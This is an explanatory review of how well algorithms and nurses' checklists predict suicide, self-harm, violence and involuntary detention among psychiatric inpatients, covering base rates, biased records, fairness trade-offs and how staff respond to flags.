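In the largest recent review, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies published between 2015 and 2025. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm that led to hospital treatment. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the models had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, both with a specificity of 95%. The models therefore rated more than half of the people who went on to self-harm or die by suicide as low risk. At the rates of suicide and self-harm in these studies, 6% of suicide flags and 17% of self-harm flags were correct. The review concluded that the models were no better than the older paper questionnaires.

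The same models can do well on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The pooled AUC for self-harm was 0.80. Base rates do not affect the AUC, so developers can truthfully report a high AUC for a model whose flags are mostly wrong.

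Case-control studies compare people who self-harmed with a selected group who did not. Thirteen such estimates for self-harm had a pooled AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, far better than the studies that followed whole groups. Because case-control samples often include equal numbers of people who did and did not self-harm, the share of flags that are correct is also much higher than it would be on a ward. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

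Where a study reported several thresholds, the review used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores, which makes the models look less sensitive than they could be. The review also used the longest follow-up period available, which favoured the models because more people have the outcome over a longer period.

Most of the 53 studies were not about inpatients. Five that were, or that followed people after a psychiatric admission, had these results:

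| Patients | Outcome | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, aged 18-30 | Self-harm, over a year or more | 4.6% | 73% | 70% | 11% |
| US, aged 12-20 | Self-harm, 90 days | 1.8% | 80% | 76% | 6% |
| US veterans | Suicide, 180 days | 0.1% | 45% | 96% | 1.6% |
| US veterans | Suicide, one year | 0.3% | 22% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Denmark, after discharge | Suicide, 30 days | 0.1% | 52% | 82% | 0.3% |

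The suicide results are close to or worse than those in the worked example. In the Danish study, about one flag in 330 was correct. The self-harm base rates are lower than those on wards, probably because the review counted only self-harm that led to hospital treatment and most of these studies looked at the months after a stay. The American study of young people had only about ten cases among 558 patients, so its 80% sensitivity means that roughly eight were correctly identified.

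*A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* (Liang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model closer to what a ward nurse would want. It used the records of 477 people with schizophrenia in a hospital in Liaoning, China. One part of the model used 18 facts recorded at admission, such as age and past self-harm, and the other used 39 aspects of behaviour that nurses rated every week. The AUC was 0.76 for the admission facts alone, 0.85 for the nurses' ratings alone and 0.90 for the two together, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 78% for the combined model. The most informative ratings included negative remarks about oneself, reported depression, poor sleep, crying and talking less to other people. Nurses notice most of these things by spending time with patients, so a ward that cut back on conversation would also lose the model's best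 information.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The percentages match a test group of 143 patients, of whom 48 had self-harmed, and about 66% of the flags in that group were correct. But exactly a third of the 477 patients had self-harmed, which looks more like a ratio the researchers chose than a natural rate. If only 10% of patients self-harmed, about 30% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The researchers also excluded anyone who first self-harmed in the first week, because there were too few earlier ratings. That is a serious gap, since NCISH found that 14% of inpatients who died by suicide did so within seven days of admission. Nobody has yet shown that the model works at another hospital.

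Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* reported on a Massachusetts General Hospital study of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals, which found that models improved on clinicians' standard assessments. Spittal and colleagues included what appears to be the same study, led by Kate Bentley. They calculated a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 87% over 180 days, but only 2.2% of the flags were correct.

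According to NCISH, staff at the last contact had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent for 81% of UK patients who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023. This does not show that the staff were careless, because if staff rate nearly everyone as low risk and nearly everyone survives, most deaths will still come from the low-risk group. The same problem affects software, so "low risk" is a dangerous label whether a nurse or a model assigns it.

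### Language models and clinical notes

Language models might be able to use details in clinical notes that a table of diagnoses leaves out, such as a broken relationship or a remark about being a burden. Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, using 4,584 American veterans who had died by suicide and 22,657 who had not. They removed all notes from the last six days before a death so that the models could not simply detect a crisis that staff had already recorded.

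The best AUC was 0.644 with the notes alone. Adding 61 facts from the patients' records, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, raised it to 0.748. In most comparisons, the language models did slightly better than a program that only counted words.

This was a hard test because the researchers had matched each person who died with living veterans who had similar scores on the Veterans Health Administration's existing risk model, so the notes could improve prediction only by adding information that the score had missed. The researchers also used small models that turn text into numbers, without training them further on veterans' notes. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models now available. Other researchers have started testing those. McCoy and Perlis (2025) had shown that a large language model could estimate suicide risk from hospital discharge notes, and went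 on to test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Language models may be more useful for finding past self-harm than for predicting it. Prediction is limited by the base rate and by what staff never wrote down, and better reading of the notes changes neither. Hospital records often mention self-harm only in free text, which makes it hard to count. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on finding episodes of self-harm and working out when they had happened. The model ran on local computers, so patients' notes did not have to go to an outside company. It scored 0.88 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of real episodes found with the share of findings that are right, against 0.85 for an older type of model. A nurse could use a list of past episodes to start a conversation,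 and could check each entry against the notes.

### Why official advice in England is against risk categories

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised against risk tools in 2022, partly because they predict poorly. If hospitals treat only the high-risk group, most of the people who will die go untreated, and most of those treated would have survived anyway. Spittal and colleagues did not think the newer models justified changing the advice.

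Another reason is that patients can get help without anyone ranking their risk. Talking therapies, short follow-up contacts and safety plans (written agreements on what to do and whom to call in a crisis) all reduce repeated self-harm, and none requires a score. After an episode of self-harm, NICE says a mental health professional should talk with the patient about why it happened and what they need, and make sure they are offered that care. Spittal and colleagues also worry that risk scores can falsely reassure staff and turn an assessment into a form to fill in. Patients in the UK and Australia have complained about impersonal tick boxes.

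NCISH describes NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying Safe from Suicide*, as part of a move from sorting patients by suicide risk towards a more personal approach to assessment and care. NCISH also advises that risk scales, categories and tools "should not be used to predict suicide risk". This advice applies to a nurse's rating of "low, medium or high" as much as to a computer's percentage, so replacing the nurse's rating with a more sophisticated one would not satisfy it.

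Practice in the United States is more mixed. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in mental health services about suicidal thoughts. The Veterans Health Administration also uses an algorithm called REACH-VET to pick out patients for closer follow-up.

Under the English advice, ward staff must still decide at night which patients to check every 15 minutes and which every hour. Supporters of the guidance would answer that a patient's own account of what is wrong gives staff a reason for the decision and something they can act on, while a score gives them neither. That seems right for a patient who talks, but it helps less with one who hides what they are planning.

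*Mental health* (2026), published on 26 November by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), examined the care of Lucy, a patient who had self-harmed on a ward. The investigators asked how hospitals can keep people at risk safe while respecting their dignity and human rights, and they looked at the organisation as well as the individual. They used AI to help collate and analyse the evidence.

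### What a weak prediction could justify

Defenders of prediction can accept all of these numbers and still argue that the models are useful, because whether a 1.2% chance of being right is too low depends on what happens to the 98.8% of patients who are flagged wrongly. If a flag leads to a friendly phone call in the week after discharge, staff would make about 84 calls to reach one person who would otherwise die, and hardly anyone would object to the other 83. If it leads to a nurse within arm's reach day and night, or to a cancelled discharge, about 83 people would lose their privacy or liberty for every one who might benefit.

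Some economic evidence supports this. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a programme of contact and follow-up was worth its cost if the model had a sensitivity of at least 17% at a specificity of 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, the minimum sensitivity was 36%. The pooled models meet both thresholds. But the simulation does not cover the people the model misses, who at these sensitivities outnumber those it finds.

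A hospital should offer cheap, harmless help to everybody, which requires no model. The argument for prediction therefore works best for help that is harmless but too scarce to give to all, such as therapy with a long waiting list. It also depends on patients being free to refuse. In the American survey described earlier, nearly half of the clinicians would have sent a flagged patient to an emergency department or an inpatient unit, and a patient on a locked ward may find it hard to turn down help that comes with a high-risk label. Prediction is more accurate for self-harm than for suicide, but even if 51% of flagged patients were flagged correctly, nearly half of those put under close watch would be there by mistake.

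A risk score for the next year describes what sort of person a patient is, and there may be little that staff can do about it tonight. A warning for the next day or week can follow changes in the patient's mood, and it applies only for that period. In *Dynamic prediction of inpatient self harm and suicide attempts*, Kyron, McCullough and colleagues used admission records and daily questionnaires to predict self-harm over the next seven days. The questionnaires were filled in by 17,508 psychiatric inpatients about their own mental health, so patients take part in this kind of prediction and can see what they are telling the hospital.

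Predictions of self-harm are less often right over shorter periods because fewer people self-harm in a week than in a year. Spittal and colleagues give a self-harm rate of 6.5% in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but 2.1% in the first four weeks. If a model were 20 times as likely to flag someone who would self-harm as someone who would not, it would be much better than the models they reviewed. Even so, only 58% of the people it flagged would self-harm when it was predicting over the year, and only 30% when it was predicting over four weeks.

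If one in 10 patients on a ward self-harm over two weeks and the risk is spread evenly, about 5% do so each week and 0.7% each day. With 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 24% of weekly flags would be correct, but only about 4% of daily flags. A ward of 20 would get about two daily flags, and one would be correct about every 12 days. If a nurse responded to each flag by asking how the patient is, that would mean two conversations a day, which patients ought to be getting anyway. Searching the patient's room each time would soon become intolerable.

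Short-term models might well be more accurate than this, because signs of distress often grow stronger shortly before an event. In the Chinese study, which supports that, weekly ratings predicted better than facts from admission. But some patients give few signs. Clinicians notified NCISH of 25 suspected suicides by inpatients in England between January and early December 2025, and only six of the patients had self-harmed in the 24 hours before they died. Camera alerts cover an even shorter period, since they respond to something already happening.

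### How treatment distorts the training data

All of these models learn from patients whom staff were trying to keep safe. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have obvious warning signs, and 30 of them would self-harm without extra care. Staff spend more time with these patients and prevent 20 of them from self-harming, so the records show only 10 who did. Another 100 patients seem calmer and get ordinary care, and 12 of them self-harm. An algorithm trained on these records will give the calmer group the higher score, 12% against 10%.

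The model would pass the usual test, in which its developers try it on other patients from the same hospital. Those patients had received the same care, so the predictions would match what happened. The mistake would appear only once staff relied on the scores and moved their attention to the calmer group. Then up to 30 of the first group would self-harm, as they would have done before without the extra care.

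The distortion may also make published predictive values too low. If staff respond to a flag and the patient comes to no harm, the flag counts as a false alarm, even if the response saved the patient's life. For suicide, though, the true values would still be low. Even if care had prevented half of the suicides that would otherwise have occurred among flagged patients in the worked example, only about 2.4% of flags would have been correct.

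Once a hospital uses a model, the model's flags affect later patient records. REACH-VET directs extra follow-up to veterans with high scores, so later models trained on those veterans' records learn partly from the effects of REACH-VET. Levy and colleagues compared each person who died with people who had similar REACH-VET scores, which reduces the problem because the two groups had probably been offered similar help. The comparison cannot show what would have happened to any of them without that help.

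Changes in policy can also make a model's training data out of date. England now requires follow-up within 72 hours of discharge. In 2013-2016, suicides in the first week after discharge were most common on days three and five, counting the day of discharge as day one. In 2020-2023, they were most common on days four and six. NCISH is concerned that early follow-up may have postponed some deaths without preventing them. A model trained on the older records would direct attention to days three and five, which are no longer the peak.

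Developers can reduce the distortion by including in the model what care each patient received and when. This works only if the notes record the relevant care, and a nurse who sat up with a patient until three in the morning may have written only "settled overnight". A trial that randomly assigned wards to use a score or not would avoid most of the problem, because researchers could compare how many patients self-harmed in each group without knowing which individual predictions were right.

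## Predicting violence, and which patients are wrongly flagged

Nurses on many wards already predict violence with a checklist that takes a few minutes, so new software has to improve on that. Violence is easier to predict than suicide because it is much more common and often builds up in front of other people. A false warning of violence may make staff frightened of the patient, which is a different harm from the excessive observation that may follow a false warning of suicide.

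### What nurses score on a checklist

The Brøset Violence Checklist, from Norway, covers six signs a nurse can observe: confusion, irritability, boisterous behaviour, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. Each counts for one point, and the total is used to assess the risk of violence over the next 24 hours. In *The Predictive Properties of Violence Risk Instruments May Increase by Adding Items*, nurses scored patients after spending about an hour with them on each shift. According to the guidelines quoted in *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a score of 0 means low risk, a score of 1 or 2 calls for preventive measures, and at 3 or more staff should act immediately and prepare to manage an attack.

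The Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), from Australia, also estimates risk over the next 24 hours. Its seven items are irritability, impulsivity, negative attitudes, verbal threats, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, and anger when staff refuse a request. Several of these describe how the patient gets on with staff, so patients on a ward that refuses more requests will probably score higher.

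The checklists can be accurate. *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* combined the Brøset score with the nurse's own overall rating of the risk. The AUC for physical attacks was 0.95 among the 219 newly admitted patients used to develop the measure, and 0.89 among 300 others. Results for DASA vary more. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, a 2026 Canadian study by Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, cites AUCs between 0.61 and 0.82.

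Even a good checklist produces many false alarms when nurses fill it in several times a day. Hvidhjelm and Holst (2025), in *Predictive Validity of the Brøset Violence Checklist in a Secured Institution*, analysed 153,262 ratings made over two and a half years in a Danish institution for offenders with intellectual disabilities. Staff recorded 1,325 severe violent incidents in that time, about one for every 116 ratings. At that rate, if a checklist caught three quarters of the incidents and gave a low score 95% of the time when no incident followed, only about one high score in nine would come before an incident.

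Low scores can also mislead. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention* describes a hospital where staff recorded 107 injuries in a year. The patient responsible had a Brøset score of 0 in 40 cases and a score of 1 in 16. Some of these attacks may have come without warning. In other cases the score may have been careless, since nurses who have to fill in a form every shift will sometimes enter a zero without much thought for a patient who has been calm for weeks.

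The better evidence is about what happens when wards act on the scores. In a Swiss randomised trial published by Christoph Abderhalden and colleagues in 2008, some acute wards scored newly admitted patients and had to consider preventive steps for anyone at high risk. These wards had about 41% fewer severe aggressive incidents than the control wards and used coercive measures about 27% less. Staff knew which group their ward was in and recorded the incidents themselves, which could have exaggerated the effect. In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) judged that the practical benefits of such tools were still moderate, and noted that a full structured assessment can take from minutes to hours.

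### Software that reads the notes

Menger and colleagues wanted to predict violence without giving nurses another form to fill in. They took notes that psychiatrists and nurses had written in the four weeks before admission and the first 24 hours on the ward, converted the text into numbers, and trained a model to predict violence during the rest of the patient's first four weeks there. Violence included verbal threats against another person as well as physical attacks. The data came from 3,189 admissions at a university hospital in Utrecht and 3,253 at a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. Staff reported at least one incident in 9.1% of the Utrecht admissions and 7.7% of the Rotterdam admissions.

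The researchers then tried each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients.

| Patients from | Model trained in | AUC | Violent admissions flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.80 | 97 of 290 | 34% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.72 | 72 of 290 | 25% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.76 | 83 of 247 | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.64 | 33 of 247 | 13% |

At the site where it was developed, each model missed two thirds of the admissions in which the patient became violent, and about a third of its flags were right. The Utrecht model did much worse in Rotterdam, where 13% of its flags were right, compared with 7.7% if patients had been picked at random.

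Patients in Rotterdam were on average 12 years older than those in Utrecht, and more of them had problems with alcohol or drugs. Staff also write differently at the two hospitals. Words such as "door" and "colleague" were among the most reliable signs of later violence in Utrecht, whereas in Rotterdam they were "office" and "staff". A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere should therefore expect it to perform worse than advertised, perhaps much worse. Training a new model locally worked about as well in Rotterdam as in Utrecht, but a small hospital may have too few incidents to do that.

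These AUCs are lower than the best Brøset results, but the comparison puts the software at a disadvantage. Nurses score the checklist every shift with the patient in front of them, while the Dutch models made one four-week forecast from staff notes written by the end of the first day.

*Predicting mechanical restraint of psychiatric inpatients by applying machine learning* (Danielsen, Fenger and colleagues, 2019), a Danish study, used data available one hour after admission to predict whether staff would mechanically restrain a patient, usually by strapping them to a bed, within the first three days. Across 8,869 admissions, staff restrained 100 patients in that period. The model had an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 94%. These figures imply that about one flag in ten was correct. Nine of the ten strongest predictors came from the clinical notes.

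The most recent of these models, PRIME, predicts only 24 hours ahead, like the checklists. Dolatabadi and colleagues built it from the records of 4,651 patients at Waypoint, an Ontario psychiatric hospital with forensic and ordinary wards. It uses up to a week of diagnoses, medication, sleep, meals, vital signs and past incidents to predict any adverse event, including self-harm and violence. On 2024 data its AUC was 0.81, against 0.61 for DASA.

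The gap is large, but the test favoured PRIME. DASA predicts aggression, but here it also had to predict self-harm. The researchers also reduced its score to "at risk" or "not at risk", which loses information. PRIME caught only about 30% of the events, although the same design had caught about 75% in the earlier tests the researchers used to choose it.

Dolatabadi and colleagues call PRIME's calibration strong, based on a Brier score of 0.036. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. There were 2,106 events in 48,313 encounters, or about 4.4%, and giving every patient a risk of 4.4% would score roughly 0.042. PRIME improves on that by only about 0.006. The hospital had not yet tried the software on a working ward.

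Most of the research is weaker than these three studies. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of complex models. Eight of the studies were about inpatients, and most of the others were about crime. Only three of the 38 tested a model on outside data, and only eight reported on calibration. The review rated 31 studies at high risk of bias.

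The most common weakness was too little data. For methods this complex, the review looked for at least 20 violent cases for each variable in the model, but half of the 40 models had fewer than ten per variable. With so few cases, an algorithm can learn coincidences, such as three violent patients being left-handed, and then predict poorly for new patients. AUCs across the review ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and the highest deserve suspicion.

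Another problem is that the inpatient studies in the review predicted violence over an average of about 45 weeks, much longer than most acute admissions. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommended predictions that change as the patient's condition changes, which the checklists already provide.

### Sensors that warn minutes ahead

Wrist-worn sensors predict aggression over a far shorter period. Tales Imbiriba and colleagues tested them in 2023 with 70 young people with autism in American psychiatric hospitals. Observers recorded 6,665 episodes of aggressive behaviour over 497 hours. The best model predicted an episode three minutes before it started with an AUC of 0.80.

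Those episodes came about 13 times an hour. Roughly 60% were self-injury, and fewer than one in ten involved aggression towards another person. An adult ward might have one assault a week, which makes false alarms a much larger problem. If 20 patients wore wristbands for 16 waking hours a day, and the software made a new prediction for each of them every three minutes, it would make 6,400 predictions a day. Even with a specificity of 99%, staff would get about 64 false alarms a day, or four an hour, and would soon stop responding to them.

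Sensors might work better for a few patients who have frequent outbursts and agree to wear them. The wristband could also warn the patient, who might want to leave a noisy room before anyone else notices a problem. Sensors could probably detect poor sleep more easily than an imminent assault. One of the Brøset studies added a score for disturbed sleep to the next day's checklist, and a sensor could record this without a nurse opening the door.

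### What the records count as violence

All these models learn from events that staff chose to write down. In the Dutch hospitals, staff had to report every violent incident, and those involved filled in the form. But someone still has to decide whether a raised voice was a threat. Suppose 20 patients shout at a nurse on each of two wards, and staff report 16 of these patients on one ward and eight on the other. An algorithm trained on those forms will rate patients on the first ward as twice as dangerous. Testing it on more forms from the same wards will seem to confirm this, because those forms will reflect the same difference in reporting.

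The same thing can happen between groups of patients on one ward. If staff are more frightened of young Black men than of older white women, they may report behaviour in the men that they would overlook in the women. Removing ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because the data still include the extra incident forms, and details such as postcode and past police contact that differ between the groups.

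A model that predicts violence can depend heavily on what staff have already done. In the Dutch notes, the words that predicted violence included "emergency medication" and the abbreviation for an emergency detention order in Utrecht, and "seclusion room" in Rotterdam. The phrase "status voluntary" was associated with less violence. These predictors are sensible, because a patient whom staff have already secluded is probably more likely to be violent later. But they also give a higher score to a patient who met a forceful response early in an admission, whether or not that response was justified. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025) reports a similar dependence in a Dutch model, whose strongest predictor was an earlier episode of compulsory care.

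Restraint is an even less direct measure of violence, because a restraint record reflects a decision by staff. That decision depends on the patient's behaviour, but also on the number of staff on shift, their experience and the ward's usual practice. The Danish score is therefore not a measure of how dangerous someone is.

Restraint is the right outcome to predict for the Danish researchers' purpose, though. *Big data can spot psychiatric inpatients* (Hansen, 2019) reports that they wanted an early warning system to identify patients who could benefit from more intensive treatment. If the goal is to restrain fewer people, the model needs to predict whom staff will restrain, for bad reasons as well as good ones.

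Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only physical assaults that cause an injury, since staff have less discretion over whether to record those. This leaves far fewer cases to learn from, and many existing models already have too few. Menger and colleagues did not separate incidents by severity, so a shouted threat counted the same as a punch.

### Which patients staff and software get wrong

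Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH) in Toronto studied the records of 7,424 patients over 12,650 stays between 2016 and 2022. They looked for patients whom staff had rated as high risk but who did not become violent. These apparent false alarms were more common among men than women, and among Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients than white patients.

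After the researchers adjusted for all the factors together, the differences by sex and ethnicity shrank or were no longer statistically significant. Patients in supportive or unstable housing were still more likely to get a false alarm than homeowners, and patients with most other diagnoses were still more likely to get one than those with depression or anxiety. Patients brought in by police were 2.14 times as likely to get one as those who had admitted themselves. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that the researchers were worried clinicians were using police involvement as a cue for risk.

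Ethnicity still matters. If police are more likely to bring in Black people in a crisis, and staff then treat arrival with the police as a warning sign, Black patients will get more false alarms even if every nurse treats them the same as white patients who arrived that way. The adjusted figures help a hospital find the source of the difference, while the unadjusted ones describe what Black patients experience. Dharma and colleagues concluded that the inequities came mainly from systemic factors such as police admission and housing, along with severe mental illness.

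As with self-harm, some of these false alarms may have been correct warnings of violence that staff then prevented. This could explain part of the difference between groups only if staff prevented more violence in some groups than in others.

PRIME missed most adverse events among Black and First Nations patients, whereas staff at another Ontario hospital over-predicted violence by Black patients. PRIME caught 38% of adverse events among white patients but only 16% among Black and First Nations patients. Its AUC was 0.84 for white patients and 0.69 for Black patients.

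Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute this to small numbers. The 2024 test included only 73 Black patients and 19 First Nations patients, so a few more patients could change the figures for those groups a lot. But the records for these groups might also be worse. If staff more readily report minor incidents by Black patients, those incidents will be harder to predict from the patient's condition, because whether they are recorded depends partly on who was on duty.

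Missing an event is also unjust when a flag would have brought help. PRIME covers self-harm as well as violence, and a Black patient about to self-harm would be less likely than a white patient to get a visit prompted by a PRIME flag. Whether a group is better off with more flags or fewer depends on what staff do in response, and a single percentage for "bias" does not show this.

### Why two reasonable rules of fairness conflict

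A hospital might expect a fair model's flags to be equally reliable across patient groups, and patients who will not be violent to be equally unlikely to be flagged in each group. When recorded rates of violence differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot meet both conditions while also catching the same share of violent patients in each group.

In an invented example, staff record violence by 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B. The model has a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 50% in both groups.

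| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as violent | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Non-violent patients flagged | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

A flag is right half the time in either group, so the hospital can say that it treats everyone alike. But a peaceful patient in group B is more than twice as likely to get a flag as a peaceful patient in group A. This follows from rearranging the predictive-value formula in the previous section:

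false-alarm rate = sensitivity × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value)

If sensitivity and positive predictive value are held fixed, the false-alarm rate rises with the base rate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this relationship in 2017, during a debate about American scores for predicting reoffending.

The hospital could insist on a false-alarm rate of 6.7% in both groups. If it also wants flags to be right half the time, it can flag only about 107 people in group B, 53 of them correctly. Sensitivity in group B then drops to 27%, and staff get no warning about 147 of the 200 violent patients, whose victims will often be other patients. Or the hospital could use a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7% in both groups. Then 69% of flags in group B would be right but only 50% in group A, so a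 nurse who treated every flag the same way would be acting on weaker evidence against patients in group A.

More computing power does not remove this trade-off unless prediction becomes nearly perfect. Someone has to choose which kind of error to equalise across patient groups, and the choice should depend on what a flag leads to. The false-alarm rate matters most if a flag leads to seclusion, because a peaceful patient then loses the most. If it leads to a conversation or an extra session with a psychologist, failing to flag a patient who becomes violent is the more serious error.

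*The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* takes this separation further. The paper defends a suicide score, but its argument also applies to violence. If a characteristic such as age or sex is associated with higher risk, including it in a model makes the forecast more accurate and is not in itself a bias. Fairness becomes an issue when someone decides how to act on the forecast, and they may have good reasons to help a lower-risk patient first. A written score also makes visible an assumption that a clinician might otherwise make without noticing.

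That works if the records are accurate. Suppose the true rate of violence in the example is 10% in both groups, and group B's recorded rate is higher only because staff report things there that they would overlook in group A. If the model flags the extra cases as often as the real ones, only 60 of its 240 flags in group B (25%) are correct, but the hospital's own check would still show 50%. The forecast is then unfair, and a careful decision afterwards cannot fully correct it, because the person deciding does not know which recorded incidents to disbelieve.

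### Whether a flag can cause the conflict it predicts

When a patient is flagged for violence, two nurses may come to the door instead of one. Staff may stand further away, cancel an afternoon's leave or refuse a cigarette break because they are worried about what might happen outside. If the patient gets angry, that can raise the risk score, because anger at a refused request scores a point on DASA. If the argument ends in restraint, the flag will look correct in the record.

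*Digital Technologies and Coercion in Psychiatry* gives examples of flags changing how staff treat people. Behavioural flags at the Veterans Health Administration can require a police escort whenever the patient visits, although most of the behaviour that leads to these flags is verbal. Critics have alleged that hospitals use the flags to punish people who complain about their care. In a composite case from the paper, a doctor sees suicide and violence flags on a confused man's record, sends him to a locked psychiatric unit and misses the infected wound that is causing his confusion.

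*Doubt or punish* (Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of a violence algorithm in use on wards. It followed a pilot in two acute clinics in the Netherlands. Nurses there treated a warning sign as something to look into, and tried to find other explanations for it so as not to punish a patient unnecessarily. They were just as cautious with their Brøset scores. The algorithm was supposed to flag patients before the nurses had noticed any sign, so the nurses had nothing to look into. Carboni and colleagues argue that acting on such a score means treating someone punitively for something they have not yet done. The nurses refused to do that, and if they used the scores at all, they used them to question them.

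The pilot does not show that flags provoke violence. Experienced nurses prevented that by mostly not acting on the flags, so the software can't have prevented much violence. Temporary staff who have never met the patients might be more inclined to trust the flags.

Supporters of prediction answer that early warning reduces the need for force. A nurse who knows early that a patient is getting worse can offer medication, a phone call home or a quieter room, but few choices remain once the patient is about to throw a chair. The Swiss trial supports this view, since wards using the flags had fewer incidents and less coercion. Both should have been higher if the flags mostly provoked conflict.

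But the nurses in that trial were scoring behaviour they could see, and their wards had to consider what might prevent violence. A Brøset score of 3 might mean that a patient is confused, irritable and shouting, which gives staff an idea of what to try first. A software score of 34% gives them no such guidance unless it comes with reasons, and a reason such as "previous seclusion" doesn't help them calm the patient. The trial is good evidence for structured attention to patients in their first days on a ward, but only weak evidence for software that gives a warning before there is anything to see.

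False alarms can also provoke conflict if staff respond to them harshly. Two thirds of the patients whom the Dutch models flagged at the hospitals where they were developed had no recorded violence afterwards. Moving every flagged patient to a more restrictive ward would therefore move most of them by mistake, and some would have good reason to be angry.

A randomised trial like the Swiss one could test both arguments for software. It would have to count seclusion, restraint and forced medication as well as assaults, because a ward can reduce assaults by locking more people up.

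## Using predictions to decide who is detained or released

Some models predict detention itself. The most fully reported one, from Aarhus in Denmark, predicted at the end of each voluntary stay whether the patient would be readmitted involuntarily within 180 days (Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*). A hospital could respond to such a score with an extra appointment, a longer stay or a detention order, and the law treats these very differently.

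### The Danish model

The researchers used hospital records from 2013 to 2021 in a region of about 1.3 million people. They left out anyone with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, because staff would already know these patients were at risk. The model used 1,828 pieces of information, including diagnoses, medication, blood tests, past coercion and words from the clinical notes. The researchers trained it on 85% of the patients and tested it on the rest, who had 6,010 discharges. Of these discharges, 277 (4.6%) were followed by an involuntary admission within 180 days.

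The AUC was 0.84. The share of correct flags depended on how many discharges the model flagged:

| Discharges flagged | Number flagged | Involuntary admission followed | Correct per 100 flags | Share of the 277 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 61 | 32 | 52 | 12% |
| Top 5% | 301 | 109 | 36 | 39% |
| Top 10% | 601 | 146 | 24 | 53% |
| Top 20% | 1,202 | 202 | 17 | 73% |

Perfalk and colleagues focus on the 5% setting, where 36 of every 100 flags were correct and the model missed 168 of the 277 cases. Some patients had several voluntary stays before a single detention, so the 277 cases came from 136 involuntary admissions. The model flagged 49 of these admissions at least once, with a median warning of 70 days.

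The test patients came from the same region and years as the training patients, and the researchers expect that a hospital elsewhere would have to retrain the model. The AUC was 0.79 during development and higher in the final test. With so few cases, either figure could be quite inaccurate.

Perfalk and colleagues suggest using the flags to offer closer outpatient care and crisis plans, in which patients set out in advance how they want to be treated if they become very ill. They do not propose keeping anyone in hospital. They cite a 2016 meta-analysis by de Jong and colleagues, which found that such advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by about 23%. If that held for flagged patients, 100 crisis plans would prevent roughly eight of the 36 expected compulsory admissions. The other 64 patients would have a plan they did not need, which would do them little harm.

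### Other models of detention and readmission

The Dutch model in *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* looks far more accurate. About 91% of its flags were correct, and it found just over half of the episodes of compulsory care 60 days before they began. But its strongest predictor was an earlier episode of compulsory care, and the Danish researchers excluded patients with a recent one. When they included those patients, their model's AUC during development rose from 0.79 to 0.91. So some of the Dutch model's accuracy probably comes from cases staff could have identified from the patient's history.

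Other models predict any return to hospital, voluntary or not. *Transdiagnostic early warning score for psychiatric hospitalisation* used data from 37,049 patients and kept 6,556 of them for an external test. Few models in this field have been tested this way. Aydın, Karaca and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods*, used the discharge summaries of 622 patients at one Turkish university hospital, a small sample for this purpose.

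Other studies use similar methods to explain past detentions. *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry* analysed 25,584 admissions in the Swiss canton of Vaud, and Karasch, Schmitz-Buhl and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of risk factors for involuntary psychiatric hospitalization*, added neighbourhood data to 5,764 cases in Cologne. Perfalk and colleagues point out that neither project made predictions about individual patients, although the Swiss paper has "predicting" in its title.

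There seems to be no published account of a hospital using any of these models on its patients. The closest case is the Danish restraint model described earlier, which the same group was building into its region's record system in 2024.

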